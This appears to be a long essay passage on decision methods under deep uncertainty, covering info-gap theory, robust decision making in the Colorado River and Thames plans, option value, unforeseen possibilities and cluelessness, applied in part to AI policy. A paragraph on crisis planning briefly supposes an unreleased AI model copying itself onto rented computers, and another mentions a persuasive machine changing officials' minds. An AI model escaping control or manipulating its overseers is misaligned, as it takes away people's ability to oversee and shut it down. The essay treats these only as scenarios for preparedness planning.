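Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that info-gap theory is unsuitable for severe uncertainty because it searches outwards from a guess that may be worthless. An invented example is a choice between two emergency shutdown systems for a dangerous machine. The best estimate is that the machine will arrive in 2035, but it could arrive in any year from 2027 to 2126. System A works only from 2032 to 2038. System B works in every year except 2037 and 2038, when engineers have to replace its parts. Info-gap theory ranks A as more robust because A tolerates an error of three years in either direction and B an error of only one, even though B works in 98 of the 100 possible years and A in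 7. Sniedovich drew a similar case as a graph in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009).

The ranges usually grow without limit, which is why defenders say the method isn't local. But the calculation for each option stops at its first failure, so it ignores B's success from 2039 onwards.

Sniedovich also argues, in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, that info-gap robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin, because the planner looks for the widest range in which even the worst value is acceptable. Info-gap's supporters reply that ordinary worst-case analysis needs a known worst case and their method doesn't. This seems to be a practical difference, but it doesn't answer the objection about the first guess. An engineer who has measured a beam and doubts the last decimal place has good reason to search near her estimate, while a planner guessing when superhuman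 AI will arrive has much less reason to search near that guess.

### Robust satisficing for long-term policy

A planner can also satisfice without a best guess, by looking across all the futures or probability distributions she considers plausible. Lempert's group at RAND recommends this approach for deep uncertainty and uses computers to generate the futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines whether philosophers can defend the approach as a rule for long-term policy, including policy on risks from AI.

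Mogensen and Thorstad worry about relying on best guesses, because a policy that is ideal under one probability distribution may be catastrophic under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. They think the maximin rule for a set of distributions does not fully solve this problem, because it makes the choice depend only on the most extreme distribution. In the example above, officials changed their choice when they extended the range to 60 per cent, and everything between 10 and 60 had no influence. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer to judge an option by how much of the set supports it.

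But asking "how much" may bring probabilities back in. When the planner counted the futures in which each option scored at least 70, she treated the three futures alike. She would have got the same ranking by giving each future a probability of one third and counting every success as 1 and every failure as 0. Weighting a set of probability distributions raises a similar problem. Suppose the chance of abrupt progress is either 10 or 40 per cent. If she gives the two equal weight, she is committed to a chance of 25 per cent.

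Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that no single distribution in the set may be the correct one, and that only the whole set describes what the evidence supports. In that case the weights are not probabilities of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because planners often talk about "unknown" probabilities, as if there were a true one to find. The reply doesn't work for a list of futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

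They also ask why a planner should look for an option that is *good enough* under many distributions rather than the one that is *best* under the most. Their answer treats each distribution as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If somebody then offers two versions of it, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 and 30. Under approval voting, voters can instead approve of every policy they find acceptable. Most supporters of one version will presumably approve of the other, so the split does no harm. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting. This matters for policy because anyone can divide a plan into many variants.

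This defence requires a fixed threshold. Lempert's group usually defines a satisfactory option as one with small regret, which brings back the problem with the crash programme. Suppose the planner wants a regret of at most 30 in as many futures as possible. In the original table, staged preparation meets this target in all three futures, and the other two options meet it in two each. Adding the crash programme reduces staged preparation's total to two, which ties it with the option of no preparation. With a fixed threshold of 70, staged preparation wins with or without the crash programme.

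Lempert and his colleagues use regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards when their choice is compared with what they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern much less weight. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, not merely worse than the alternatives. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, it would still be a catastrophe, but every policy would have zero regret.

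Their case for robust satisficing rests on which principles of choice seem reasonable, and they draw no firm conclusion from it. They do not claim that the method has worked, because the policies it is meant for play out over decades or centuries, and the existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools today. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but other voting methods need no threshold, and one of those might be better still.

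## Robust decision making and plans that adapt

Rules such as maximin and minimax regret need a table of options and futures, but somebody has to produce that table first, and the best option may not be in it. Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision making to deal with both problems, in the 2003 book that gave the usual definition of deep uncertainty. Analysts run a plan through hundreds to millions of simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use those failures to design a better plan.

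The procedure also lets people start planning together before they agree on a forecast. A farmers' union and a city council may never agree on how much rain will fall over the next fifty years, and an analysis that starts from a forecast can't begin until they do. They can more easily agree that a certain plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth, and then discuss whether to protect themselves against that.

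### Finding the futures that break a plan

Analysts first meet the people with a stake in the decision and list four things: the uncertainties outside their control, the policies they could adopt, the measures they will use to judge the results, and the relationships that connect the other three. The analysts then build these relationships into a computer model. In their 2003 demonstration, Lempert and his co-authors used a simple model of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. The uncertainties included how fast economies would grow and how fast they could cut the pollution that comes with growth. Four measures of success represented different values, because people disagree about how much weight to give the environment and poor countries.

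The computer then runs a proposed plan in every future. The team began with policies fixed in advance, from continuing as before to a crash effort against pollution, and none did well across all the futures. After rejecting several candidates, the team arrived at a plan that sets an environmental target for the next ten years and adjusts its policies every year to reach it, within a limit on cost. This plan did well compared with the alternatives on all four measures, over a wide range of futures. The exercise was only a demonstration, since RAND staff stood in for the governments and interest groups that would take part in a real study.

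Analysts then use an algorithm to find the pattern in thousands of failures, a step called scenario discovery. One common algorithm starts with a "box" that contains every future. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side of the box, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. The edges of the final box give a simple description of when the plan fails, such as "when growth is above 3 per cent and pollution per unit of output falls by less than 1 per cent a year".

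Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and its density, the share of futures in the box that are failures. If a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the box contains 180 futures of which 150 are failures, its coverage is 150/200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. Trimming the box might raise the density to 95 per cent but leave half the failures outside, so the analyst has to decide how much coverage to give up for higher density. Ordinary scenario planning starts with the forces that people think matter most, whereas this method builds scenarios from the plan's failures, which may depend on something that nobody had thought important.

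The analysts then revise the plan and test it again. They can add measures that limit the damage if the dangerous conditions occur or that make those conditions less likely. Finally, decision makers compare the remaining plans, because a safer plan usually costs more.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year among seven American states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) In 2010, the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manage the river together, began to study how the river system would perform over the next fifty years. They used robust decision making to look for the system's weaknesses.

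The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six patterns of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical records and evidence of earlier climates, and others from climate models. For each future, a computer model of the river and 12 reservoirs simulated every month from 2012 to 2060. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *System Reliability Analysis* (2012), one sign of failure was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.

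Scenario discovery showed that the existing rules failed the lower states when the river's flow both averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had occurred before. The climate projections were all at least 2°F warmer than the historical record, and in them these conditions occurred unless rain and snow came to at least 105 per cent of the historical average. A manager who watched only for a decline in rain and snow would have missed the danger, because even the historical average wasn't enough in a warmer climate.

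The participants then put together four packages of measures, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. One package aimed mainly at a reliable supply and another at protecting the environment. The third included every measure from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In each package, the measures that gained the most water per dollar came first.

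None of the packages had a fixed timetable. In the simulation, a manager checks three signposts every year: the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. A signpost is an observable sign of which future is arriving, and a trigger is a signpost value, fixed in advance, at which the plan changes. When the readings fall below their triggers, the manager starts the next measure on the list. In a wet future, she leaves most of the measures unbuilt.

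In futures with declining flows, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but let the lake fall too low more often. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, name saving water in cities, saving water on farms and desalinating groundwater as consistently effective. The region has since moved ahead with measures that would cause little regret in any future. Even aggressive measures could reduce the system's vulnerabilities by perhaps only half, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River*.

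Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later compared plans of this kind with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before had the highest regret in dry futures, and building everything had the highest regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans avoided both extremes, but none was best in every future. Earlier triggers protected the water supply in more futures but made the cost harder to predict. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river was about 30 per cent, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic changes such as new water prices or markets. This finding is useful because a choice rule only ranks the available options and can't show that all of them are inadequate.

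### The Thames Estuary

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses a related method called adaptive pathways, in which planners map out several sequences of actions and the points at which they could switch between them. The government approved the plan in 2012. It covers the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, along with smaller barriers and 350 kilometres of walls and embankments. According to BBC News' *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*, the plan protects more than 1.4 million people and their property, which is worth £321 billion.

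Planners for the Thames Estuary do not know how far the sea will rise. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in a high climate scenario. Sound walls will be needed however far the sea rises, so the Environment Agency, which is responsible for the plan, can maintain and raise them now. The largest and most expensive choice, whether to improve the present barrier or build a new one, can wait. Meanwhile, the agency works to keep every option open, since a new barrier would need a site that nobody has built on.

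The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people living in the floodplain, and reviews the plan regularly. The ten-year review found the sea rising at about the expected rate, and the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) concludes that the 2070 deadline for improving or replacing the barrier does not need to change. However, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising the defences upstream was brought forward by 15 years to 2050. The deadline for choosing the barrier's future was brought forward from 2050 to 2040, which leaves thirty years for the work instead of twenty.

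A trigger has to allow for the time the next step takes:

trigger = limit − (rate of change × time needed to act)

Suppose a city's flood barrier can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres during the work, so the city must start replacing the barrier by the time the sea has risen 26 centimetres. If the rate doubles just after work starts, the sea will reach the limit in 15 years, when the new barrier is only half finished. A careful planner will therefore set the deadline using the fastest rate she considers plausible.

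### What an open choice is worth

Keeping a choice open has a value of its own because people may know more later. Say a city can build a barrier for £6 billion, or raise its walls for £1 billion and decide about the barrier in 2040, when it will know whether the sea is rising slowly or fast. The walls are enough if the rise is slow, but without a barrier a fast rise causes £20 billion of damage. Ignoring interest, the costs in billions of pounds are:

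| | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier now | 6 | 6 |
| Raise the walls and never build it | 1 | 21 |
| Raise the walls and decide in 2040 | 1 | 7 |

If the two futures are equally likely, the average cost is £6 billion for building now, £11 billion for never building and £4 billion for waiting. Waiting therefore saves an average of £2 billion compared with building now, the better of the two commitments. Economists call this saving option value, and the city could reasonably pay up to that much to keep a site free. Waiting is attractive even if the probabilities are unknown, because its largest regret is £1 billion, against £5 billion for building now and £15 billion for never building.

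The saving depends on learning something by 2040 and still having time to use it. If the city knows no more in 2040 than it does today, it will face the same choice, having already paid for the walls. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a £20 billion flood before the later barrier could be ready, waiting costs £2 billion more on average, which wipes out the saving.

Some decisions about AI are lopsided in this way. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can never recall the copies, while a company that keeps them private can still publish them later. This is a reason to wait, but not a decisive one, because delay also has drawbacks for people who would have used the model, perhaps to defend themselves against attackers.

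### Attempts to apply the methods to AI

Nobody appears to have tested an AI policy in thousands of simulated futures, as the Colorado study tested rules for a river. The closest is a proposal for exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what could happen rather than predict what will. Free software would generate tens of thousands of futures, combining events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of chip factories there and a change in American export policy. Think tanks could adapt the model and find out in advance where their plans fail. The proposal has not yet led to any simulations. It also includes a warning that think tanks relying on the same model may all overlook the same thing.

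AI could reduce the work of modelling. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) asked a version of ChatGPT to turn plain-language descriptions into working models of two invented problems, pollution in a lake and a wind-power company's bids in an electricity market. It produced acceptable models after a few rounds of human correction. But the lake problem is a standard exercise with a public solution, which may have been in the system's training data. There is no such solution for a model of how governments and AI companies would behave in a crisis.

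*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to notice, take charge and have the legal power to shut those computers down. Officials can work out who that would be without knowing how likely the event is. Britain's experience shows the danger of preparing only for the most likely crisis. An influenza pandemic topped its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

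The team collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, it chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. The team did this to avoid the bias of an earlier American set, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism.

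For each scenario, raters ask whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its harm to others on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, for instance, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, helps noticeably and does no serious harm to others.

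Two kinds of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only decisive effects. Under that rule, mobilising institutions succeeded in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32 per cent. The raters also judged that 12 of 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before the crisis.

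These scores are people's judgments, not simulation results. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and describes the ranking as tentative. Governments have never tried most of these actions against an advanced AI system, so the effectiveness scores are informed guesses. So far, the method is more convincing as a list of questions for officials than as a guide to spending.

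RAND has published two arguments for resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) oppose an all-out race to build AGI before rival states do. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering its adversaries' AI-enabled military forces. They think this would help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and leave later leaders with more options. The strategy has the same aims as robust decision making, but Frelinger and Mueller draw on the stability of the Cold War, and RAND's summary mentions no simulations.

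*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should care about the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. For example, a country that adopts advanced AI at once might gain 100 units a year and lose 40 of them to such incidents. A more careful rival starts three years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The rival catches up twelve years after the first country started, when both have 720 units. If the first country loses 30 a year instead of 40, catching up takes twenty-four years. Jackson describes four hypothetical futures in which the harm from AI incidents differs, but he doesn't derive them from a simulation. A simulation could vary the delay and the losses together to find out when careful adoption leaves a country better off, although somebody would still have to estimate how much damage caution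 prevents.

### Limits of the methods

A plan that works in 23,508 futures has been tested only against the kinds of future its model can generate. The Colorado study used nearly two thousand river flows but only six patterns of demand, so another thousand flows would not have revealed a failure that occurs only under a seventh pattern. Researchers modeling an intelligence explosion could easily try thousands of growth rates, but they would also have to specify what a superhuman machine might do, and Vinge doubted that anyone could.

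Modellers have two partial answers. The first is to combine models with different weaknesses. For the river's operating rules after 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation planned a set of 400 flow sequences drawn from four methods, because none was clearly best. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains that the bureau wanted to identify conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict the future or cover every outcome. The second is to ask outsiders to attack the model. In the 2003 demonstration, a panel invented surprises that broke with existing trends, and Lempert and colleagues added these to the model and retested their plan. They then described the few futures in which the plan still failed, so that a decision maker would at least know what risk she was taking.

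People can also disagree about which plan is most robust, because counting successes and looking at the worst case can favour different plans, as they did when the government chose how far to prepare for AI. Some researchers would let people choose the measure of robustness after seeing these trade-offs. This allows an informed choice, but it also lets each group pick the measure that favours the plan it already wanted. Most measures gave similar rankings in the AI crisis study, which would avoid this problem if the same were true with more capabilities and more raters.

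Triggers are the weakest part of these methods when change is abrupt. Suppose officials want safeguards in force before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 2,000 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and a new law takes two years, that length will double six times, growing 64-fold, before the law is ready. The officials must therefore start when AI can do tasks of about 31 hours, while many people still think the danger is remote. An intelligence explosion, in which the doublings speed up, would leave them even less time.

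The obvious solution is to shorten the response. If the legislature passes the law now and an agency needs only four months to put it into effect, the trigger can be 1,000 hours. Some AI companies have made promises of this sort, known as if-then commitments, to take specified safety measures if a dangerous capability appears. But a company can weaken its own promise. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals verifiably do. Signposts may also be hard to see, since companies and governments have reasons to hide their most advanced work. The crisis-planning framework has no triggers, so a government can use it to decide what capabilities it needs but not when to pay for them.

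Reviews of these methods in practice contain more evidence about their use than about their results. The Bureau of Reclamation has used them since 2012, and an alliance of ten large American water utilities recommends them as best practice. The Thames reviews usefully check whether the plan's assumptions still hold, but they can't show how London would have done with a conventional plan, and the biggest decision is still to come. On the Colorado, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls the severity and length of the current drought unexpected. As with Shell and the oil crisis, nobody can observe how the river's managers would have coped without the study.

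The clearest evidence for adaptive plans therefore comes from models, where Bloom could run a fixed plan and an adaptive one through the same futures. The comparison probably makes the adaptive plans look better than they are, because his simulated manager starts the next project as soon as the readings cross a trigger, whereas in practice seven states first have to agree on who will pay for it. The Thames plan has a similar weakness, because the Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences and depends on other owners to raise the rest in time.

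## When the list of possible futures is incomplete

When officials chose between no, full and staged preparation for advances in AI, they had no agreed probabilities for slow, fast and abrupt progress. But every rule they tried relied on the table being complete. Suppose it left out a fourth future, in which early preparation backfires. In that future, the government's new safety agency collects copies of the leading AI models for inspection, and thieves steal them all at once.

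| | Slow | Fast | Abrupt | Backfire | Worst of first three | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 60 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Full preparation | 50 | 60 | 60 | 10 | **50** | 10 |
| Staged preparation | 85 | 75 | 30 | 60 | 30 | **30** |

Under the worst-case rule, the officials chose full preparation because it never scored below 50. It scores 10 in the new column, so under the same rule they would now choose staged preparation, which does better there because officials can stop before the agency has much worth stealing. A planner who wanted at least 50 in every future also chose full preparation, but now no option meets that standard.

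The officials were in the same position as the shopkeeper in 1900 who had not thought of the internet, and weighing the listed futures more carefully would not have helped them. Full preparation was robust only across those listed futures. Staged preparation is still the best choice under equal weighting and minimax regret, but only by luck, since a different fourth future could have counted against it.

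### Small worlds and large ones

Savage's theory, in which a rational person acts as if she had a probability for every event, also needs a complete list of possible states of the world. Exactly one state on the list must be true, and each must be detailed enough to determine the outcome of every option. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", although his modern followers treat it as the rational way to make any choice.

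Savage illustrated the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if people can always look before they leap, and large if there are some bridges they cannot cross before they come to them. A roulette player at the table is in a small world, while a government preparing for AI is in a large one.

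The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), say a person is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. By this definition, an official who forgot about theft is as unaware of it as one who had never heard of it. One of their examples is a conservationist in Australia who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might not eat the cactus, but not that it might become a pest itself. Australia did release the moth in the 1920s, and it wiped out the cactus, though some other introductions there ended badly. A possibility that nobody considered can also be a reason in favor of a decision. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, it was probably right to prefer water to coal, but its leaders did not know that burning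 coal affects the climate, which is now one of the best reasons for that choice.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list can grow. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may have considered only whether her landlord will raise the rent. If she realises that he might sell the flat, she *expands* her list, because a sale is incompatible with every possibility already on it. If she realises that interest rates could change the cost of buying, she *refines* it by splitting each old possibility into several. One could argue that the theft is a refinement too, since it could happen whether AI progress is slow, fast or abrupt. In that case the officials' list was complete but too coarse, and the scores they gave to full preparation were too high, but the theft would have surprised them just as much.

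### A column for "something else"

The obvious fix is to add a column called "something else", which decision theorists call a catch-all, and guess its probability and each option's score in it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can understand a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. De Canson defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that ordinary Bayesian theory can treat every discovery as a refinement, in which a person learns to distinguish possibilities she had lumped together.

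Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, a "subjective catch-all" that covers only what a person suspects she has left out and may later be able to describe. They use it to explain caution about cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale needed to combat climate change. A policy-maker might refuse to spray because she fears futures she can't yet describe, even if she prefers spraying in all those she can. Suppose spraying is 10 points better across the futures on her list, and she gives the catch-all a probability of 20 per cent. To refuse on these grounds, she must expect spraying to be more than 40 points worse if something else happens, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. Her colleagues can then ask why she expects the surprise to be so bad.

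She may find this hard to answer, and the higher the probability she gives the catch-all, the more her choice depends on the answer. In the original table, with equal weights, staged preparation beats full preparation by about 7 points. If "something else" has a probability of 20 per cent, full preparation overtakes staged preparation only if it scores at least 27 points more in that column. If the probability is 50 per cent, a difference of 7 points is enough. Under the worst-case rule, the new column makes all the options tie, because any of them could score 0 in some future that nobody has imagined.

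The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have shown that a person's choices can reveal both how likely she thinks she is to discover unknown consequences and how much she values them. In their 2016 model, she can have such a value even if the consequences turn out not to exist. Steele and Stefánsson take the value in a later version of this work to be how much she likes being surprised. They think she can do better than consult that preference. If earlier technologies disrupted nature and society in ways that nobody foresaw, for instance, she has reason to expect the next surprise to be unpleasant too. That seems right, although people would disagree about which technologies to count.

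### After the surprise

Once officials learn about the theft, they have to find room for it among their probabilities. The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If *A* and *B* are two rival possibilities that a person already had in mind, P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability after it, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The new possibility reduces the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. With probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 per cent for slow, fast and abrupt progress, the planner chose full preparation by 58 points to 50. If she gives the theft 20 per cent, the other three fall to 16, 16 and 48 per cent. Full preparation is then worth 48.4 points and staged preparation 52, so she switches to staged preparation.

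She would have switched for any probability of theft above about 14 per cent. Reverse Bayesianism gives a rule for shrinking the old probabilities but not for setting the new one, and here the new one determines her choice.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. You conclude that an affair is three times as likely as a warm friendship. Somebody then reminds you that your birthday is coming up and says the two may be planning a surprise party. Under reverse Bayesianism, you should still think an affair three times as likely, even though warm friends would plan a party together. The theft could also change the officials' ratios. If criminals are about to obtain the best models, rapid and uncontrolled progress becomes more likely relative to slow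 progress.

A defender of the rule can say that thinking of a party changes the meaning of "they are having an affair", so the old and new probabilities are about different claims. Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc. They allow that the rule may work in the narrower settings its supporters had in mind, such as when a scientist adds a new theory to a set of rivals of which at most one can be true. But they find no general rule for how a person should revise her beliefs after such a discovery.

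They offer more help to somebody who expects to be surprised but doesn't yet know by what. Under a principle they call Awareness Reflection, her probabilities now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, provided the only change is that she becomes aware of more possibilities. Someone planning a day at the beach might give sun 40 per cent, cloud 40 per cent, and weather she hasn't thought of 20 per cent. If she thinks she is equally likely to give the missing weather 10 or 50 per cent once she discovers what it is, she should give it the average, 30 per cent, now. Otherwise she would be ignoring the judgment of somebody who reasons as she does but knows about more possibilities.

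This gives planners a useful habit. If officials found at each of their last five reviews that they had left too little room for the unexpected, they should leave more room now. But Steele and Stefánsson's condition about what changes in between excludes cases where something else, such as a mind-altering drug, interferes with a person's thinking. If a persuasive machine were going to change the officials' minds before their next review, they would have no reason today to defer to their later opinion.

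### Counting past surprises

People can sometimes estimate the chance of something new from a record of earlier surprises. I. J. Good, the statistician who described the ultraintelligent machine, published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. By the Good–Turing rule,

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

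Suppose a hospital has recorded twenty unexpected interruptions to its work: five floods, four power cuts, three strikes, two cyberattacks and six others, each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next interruption will be of a new kind is then about 6/20, or 30 per cent. This is because if any one of the twenty had been the last to arrive, it would have been new to the hospital only if no other record was of the same kind, which is true of six.

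The answer depends partly on how the hospital sorts its records. If a manager decides that two of the six odd events were both supplier failures, only four kinds appear once and the estimate falls to 20 per cent. If she counts each flood as a different kind because each came through a different door, the estimate rises. Twenty records are also too few for a precise estimate. Even a good estimate doesn't measure how much damage the new kind of interruption would do, so she still has to guess the scores in the catch-all column.

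A more serious limitation is that the next surprise has to come from the same source as the earlier ones. A naturalist who has caught butterflies in Kent for years can estimate her chance of catching a new species there tomorrow. If she flies to Borneo, her old notebooks will barely help her make the same estimate, because almost everything she catches will be new. A singularity would be a change like this. The hospital's records come from a world in which people were the cleverest agents, and if Vinge is right about the limits of human foresight, a superhuman machine could cause kinds of trouble that never appeared in those records.

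A planner can check for a gradual change. If the source of interruptions stays the same, new kinds should become rarer as the record grows. If four of the hospital's last five interruptions were of kinds it had not recorded before, the 30 per cent figure is probably too low. But this check needs several new kinds to appear after the change begins, and an intelligence explosion might be over before the hospital had recorded them.

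### Asking what is going on

Kay and King would probably reject the 30 per cent figure. In *Radical Uncertainty*, they argue that attaching subjective probabilities to all possible futures is a mistake because it produces "spurious precision". They think a decision-maker should start by asking "what is going on here?" and answer with a story. *Well-argued but not particularly deep*, a reader's review on Bookrastinating, quotes their central recommendation to organise action around a "reference narrative" while staying open to the possibility that it is false or that another story matters more.

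Kay and King see this as work for a group. *What is going on here?*, Cottam's sympathetic account of the book, stresses that people make these stories together and bring different experience to them. The officials preparing for AI might begin with the story that danger comes from a sudden jump in ability and that preparation makes the country safer. A colleague who used to run a bank might then ask where the agency will keep the models. Her question could add the missing column to the table, which no rule for choosing among the existing columns can do. The method therefore depends on the officials inviting her and listening to her.

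Economists of Savage's school answer the attack on probabilities by arguing that decisions still depend on them. Suppose a stockpile of masks costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage in a pandemic. A finance minister who cares only about the average cost should buy it if the chance of a pandemic during the life of the masks is above 10 per cent. Bruce (2020), in *Radical uncertainty*, reports that Kay's sensible answer to questions about prediction would be "I don't know". That is honest, but the minister still has to decide whether to buy the masks, which requires judging whether the chance is above 10 per cent.

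Kay and King's pandemic example is a weaker objection to using probabilities than it looks. They write that nobody knew enough to give a probability to a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. But the minister needed only the chance of a serious pandemic from anywhere. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and at four a century, the chance of at least one in ten years is about a third. Specifying the place and month made the probability impossible to estimate, but neither detail affected whether masks would be useful.

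The sharpest reply to the book comes from Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He describes the book as an attack on the whole axiomatic approach that his father helped to found, and answers by quoting his father's two proverbs. They provide a partial defence, because they show that Savage himself said the theory doesn't fit large worlds, but Kay and King still have a case against economists who forgot this.

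Their positive advice also has a gap, because a story comes with no rule for when to give it up. Readers tend to find a well-told story more probable than it is, and a group that has built one together may be slow to notice that events no longer fit it. Bruce quotes Kay as saying that uncertainty is welcome "within the context of a secure reference narrative". For example, a family with savings and a stable government can enjoy not knowing where the children will end up living. People who take singularity stories seriously doubt that they have a secure narrative.

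### Effects that nobody can foresee

The methods described so far deal with surprises that planners may live to see. Some people who worry about a singularity also want to weigh its effects over thousands or millions of years, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) begins with the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which changes when they meet others and eventually which children people conceive. Those children do things that other children would not have done, and the effects continue indefinitely. The good and bad effects probably don't cancel out. If each effect is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, the typical size of the total after *n* effects is about 0.8 × √*n*. That is 8 after a hundred effects and 80 after ten thousand, far more than the benefit to the old lady. So nobody can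 be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out better than not helping.

Greaves thinks this is no reason not to help the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. These unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expected value, and the choice depends on the benefit to the old lady. This argument gives the two stories equal probability. But the results of equal weighting can depend on how a person divides up the possibilities, as the officials found when one of them split "abrupt" into two futures. Greaves accepts that equal weighting fails as a general rule but thinks it is safe when each story has an exact mirror image. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between these simple cases and harder ones, and concludes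 that the problem is worse than she believes.

In the harder cases, people have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life is good for the child, but it also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. Slowing down AI research raises the same problem, because it might give people time to make the technology safe or it might let a less careful developer take the lead.

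Greaves suggests describing such a person with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose the nets are 10 units better than the alternative in the short run, and her estimate of the difference in long-run effects runs from −1,000 to +1,000, depending on the distribution. The total difference runs from −990 to +1,010, so some distributions favour the nets, others favour the alternative, and she can't say which is better overall. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people who care about the very long run may have no stronger reason to pay for malaria nets than to support a charity that does far less measurable good. The argument assumes that they may choose any option unless another is better under every distribution.

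Greaves is not sure how serious the problem is. People choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also have strong reasons on both sides and no standard way to weigh them. Most people learn to live with this, and we would worry about someone who could never make such decisions. Perhaps donors should be equally relaxed about funding malaria nets. But a person who chooses a degree somewhat arbitrarily can still say she chose it for herself, while a donor who wanted to do the most good has lost her reason for giving to one charity over another.

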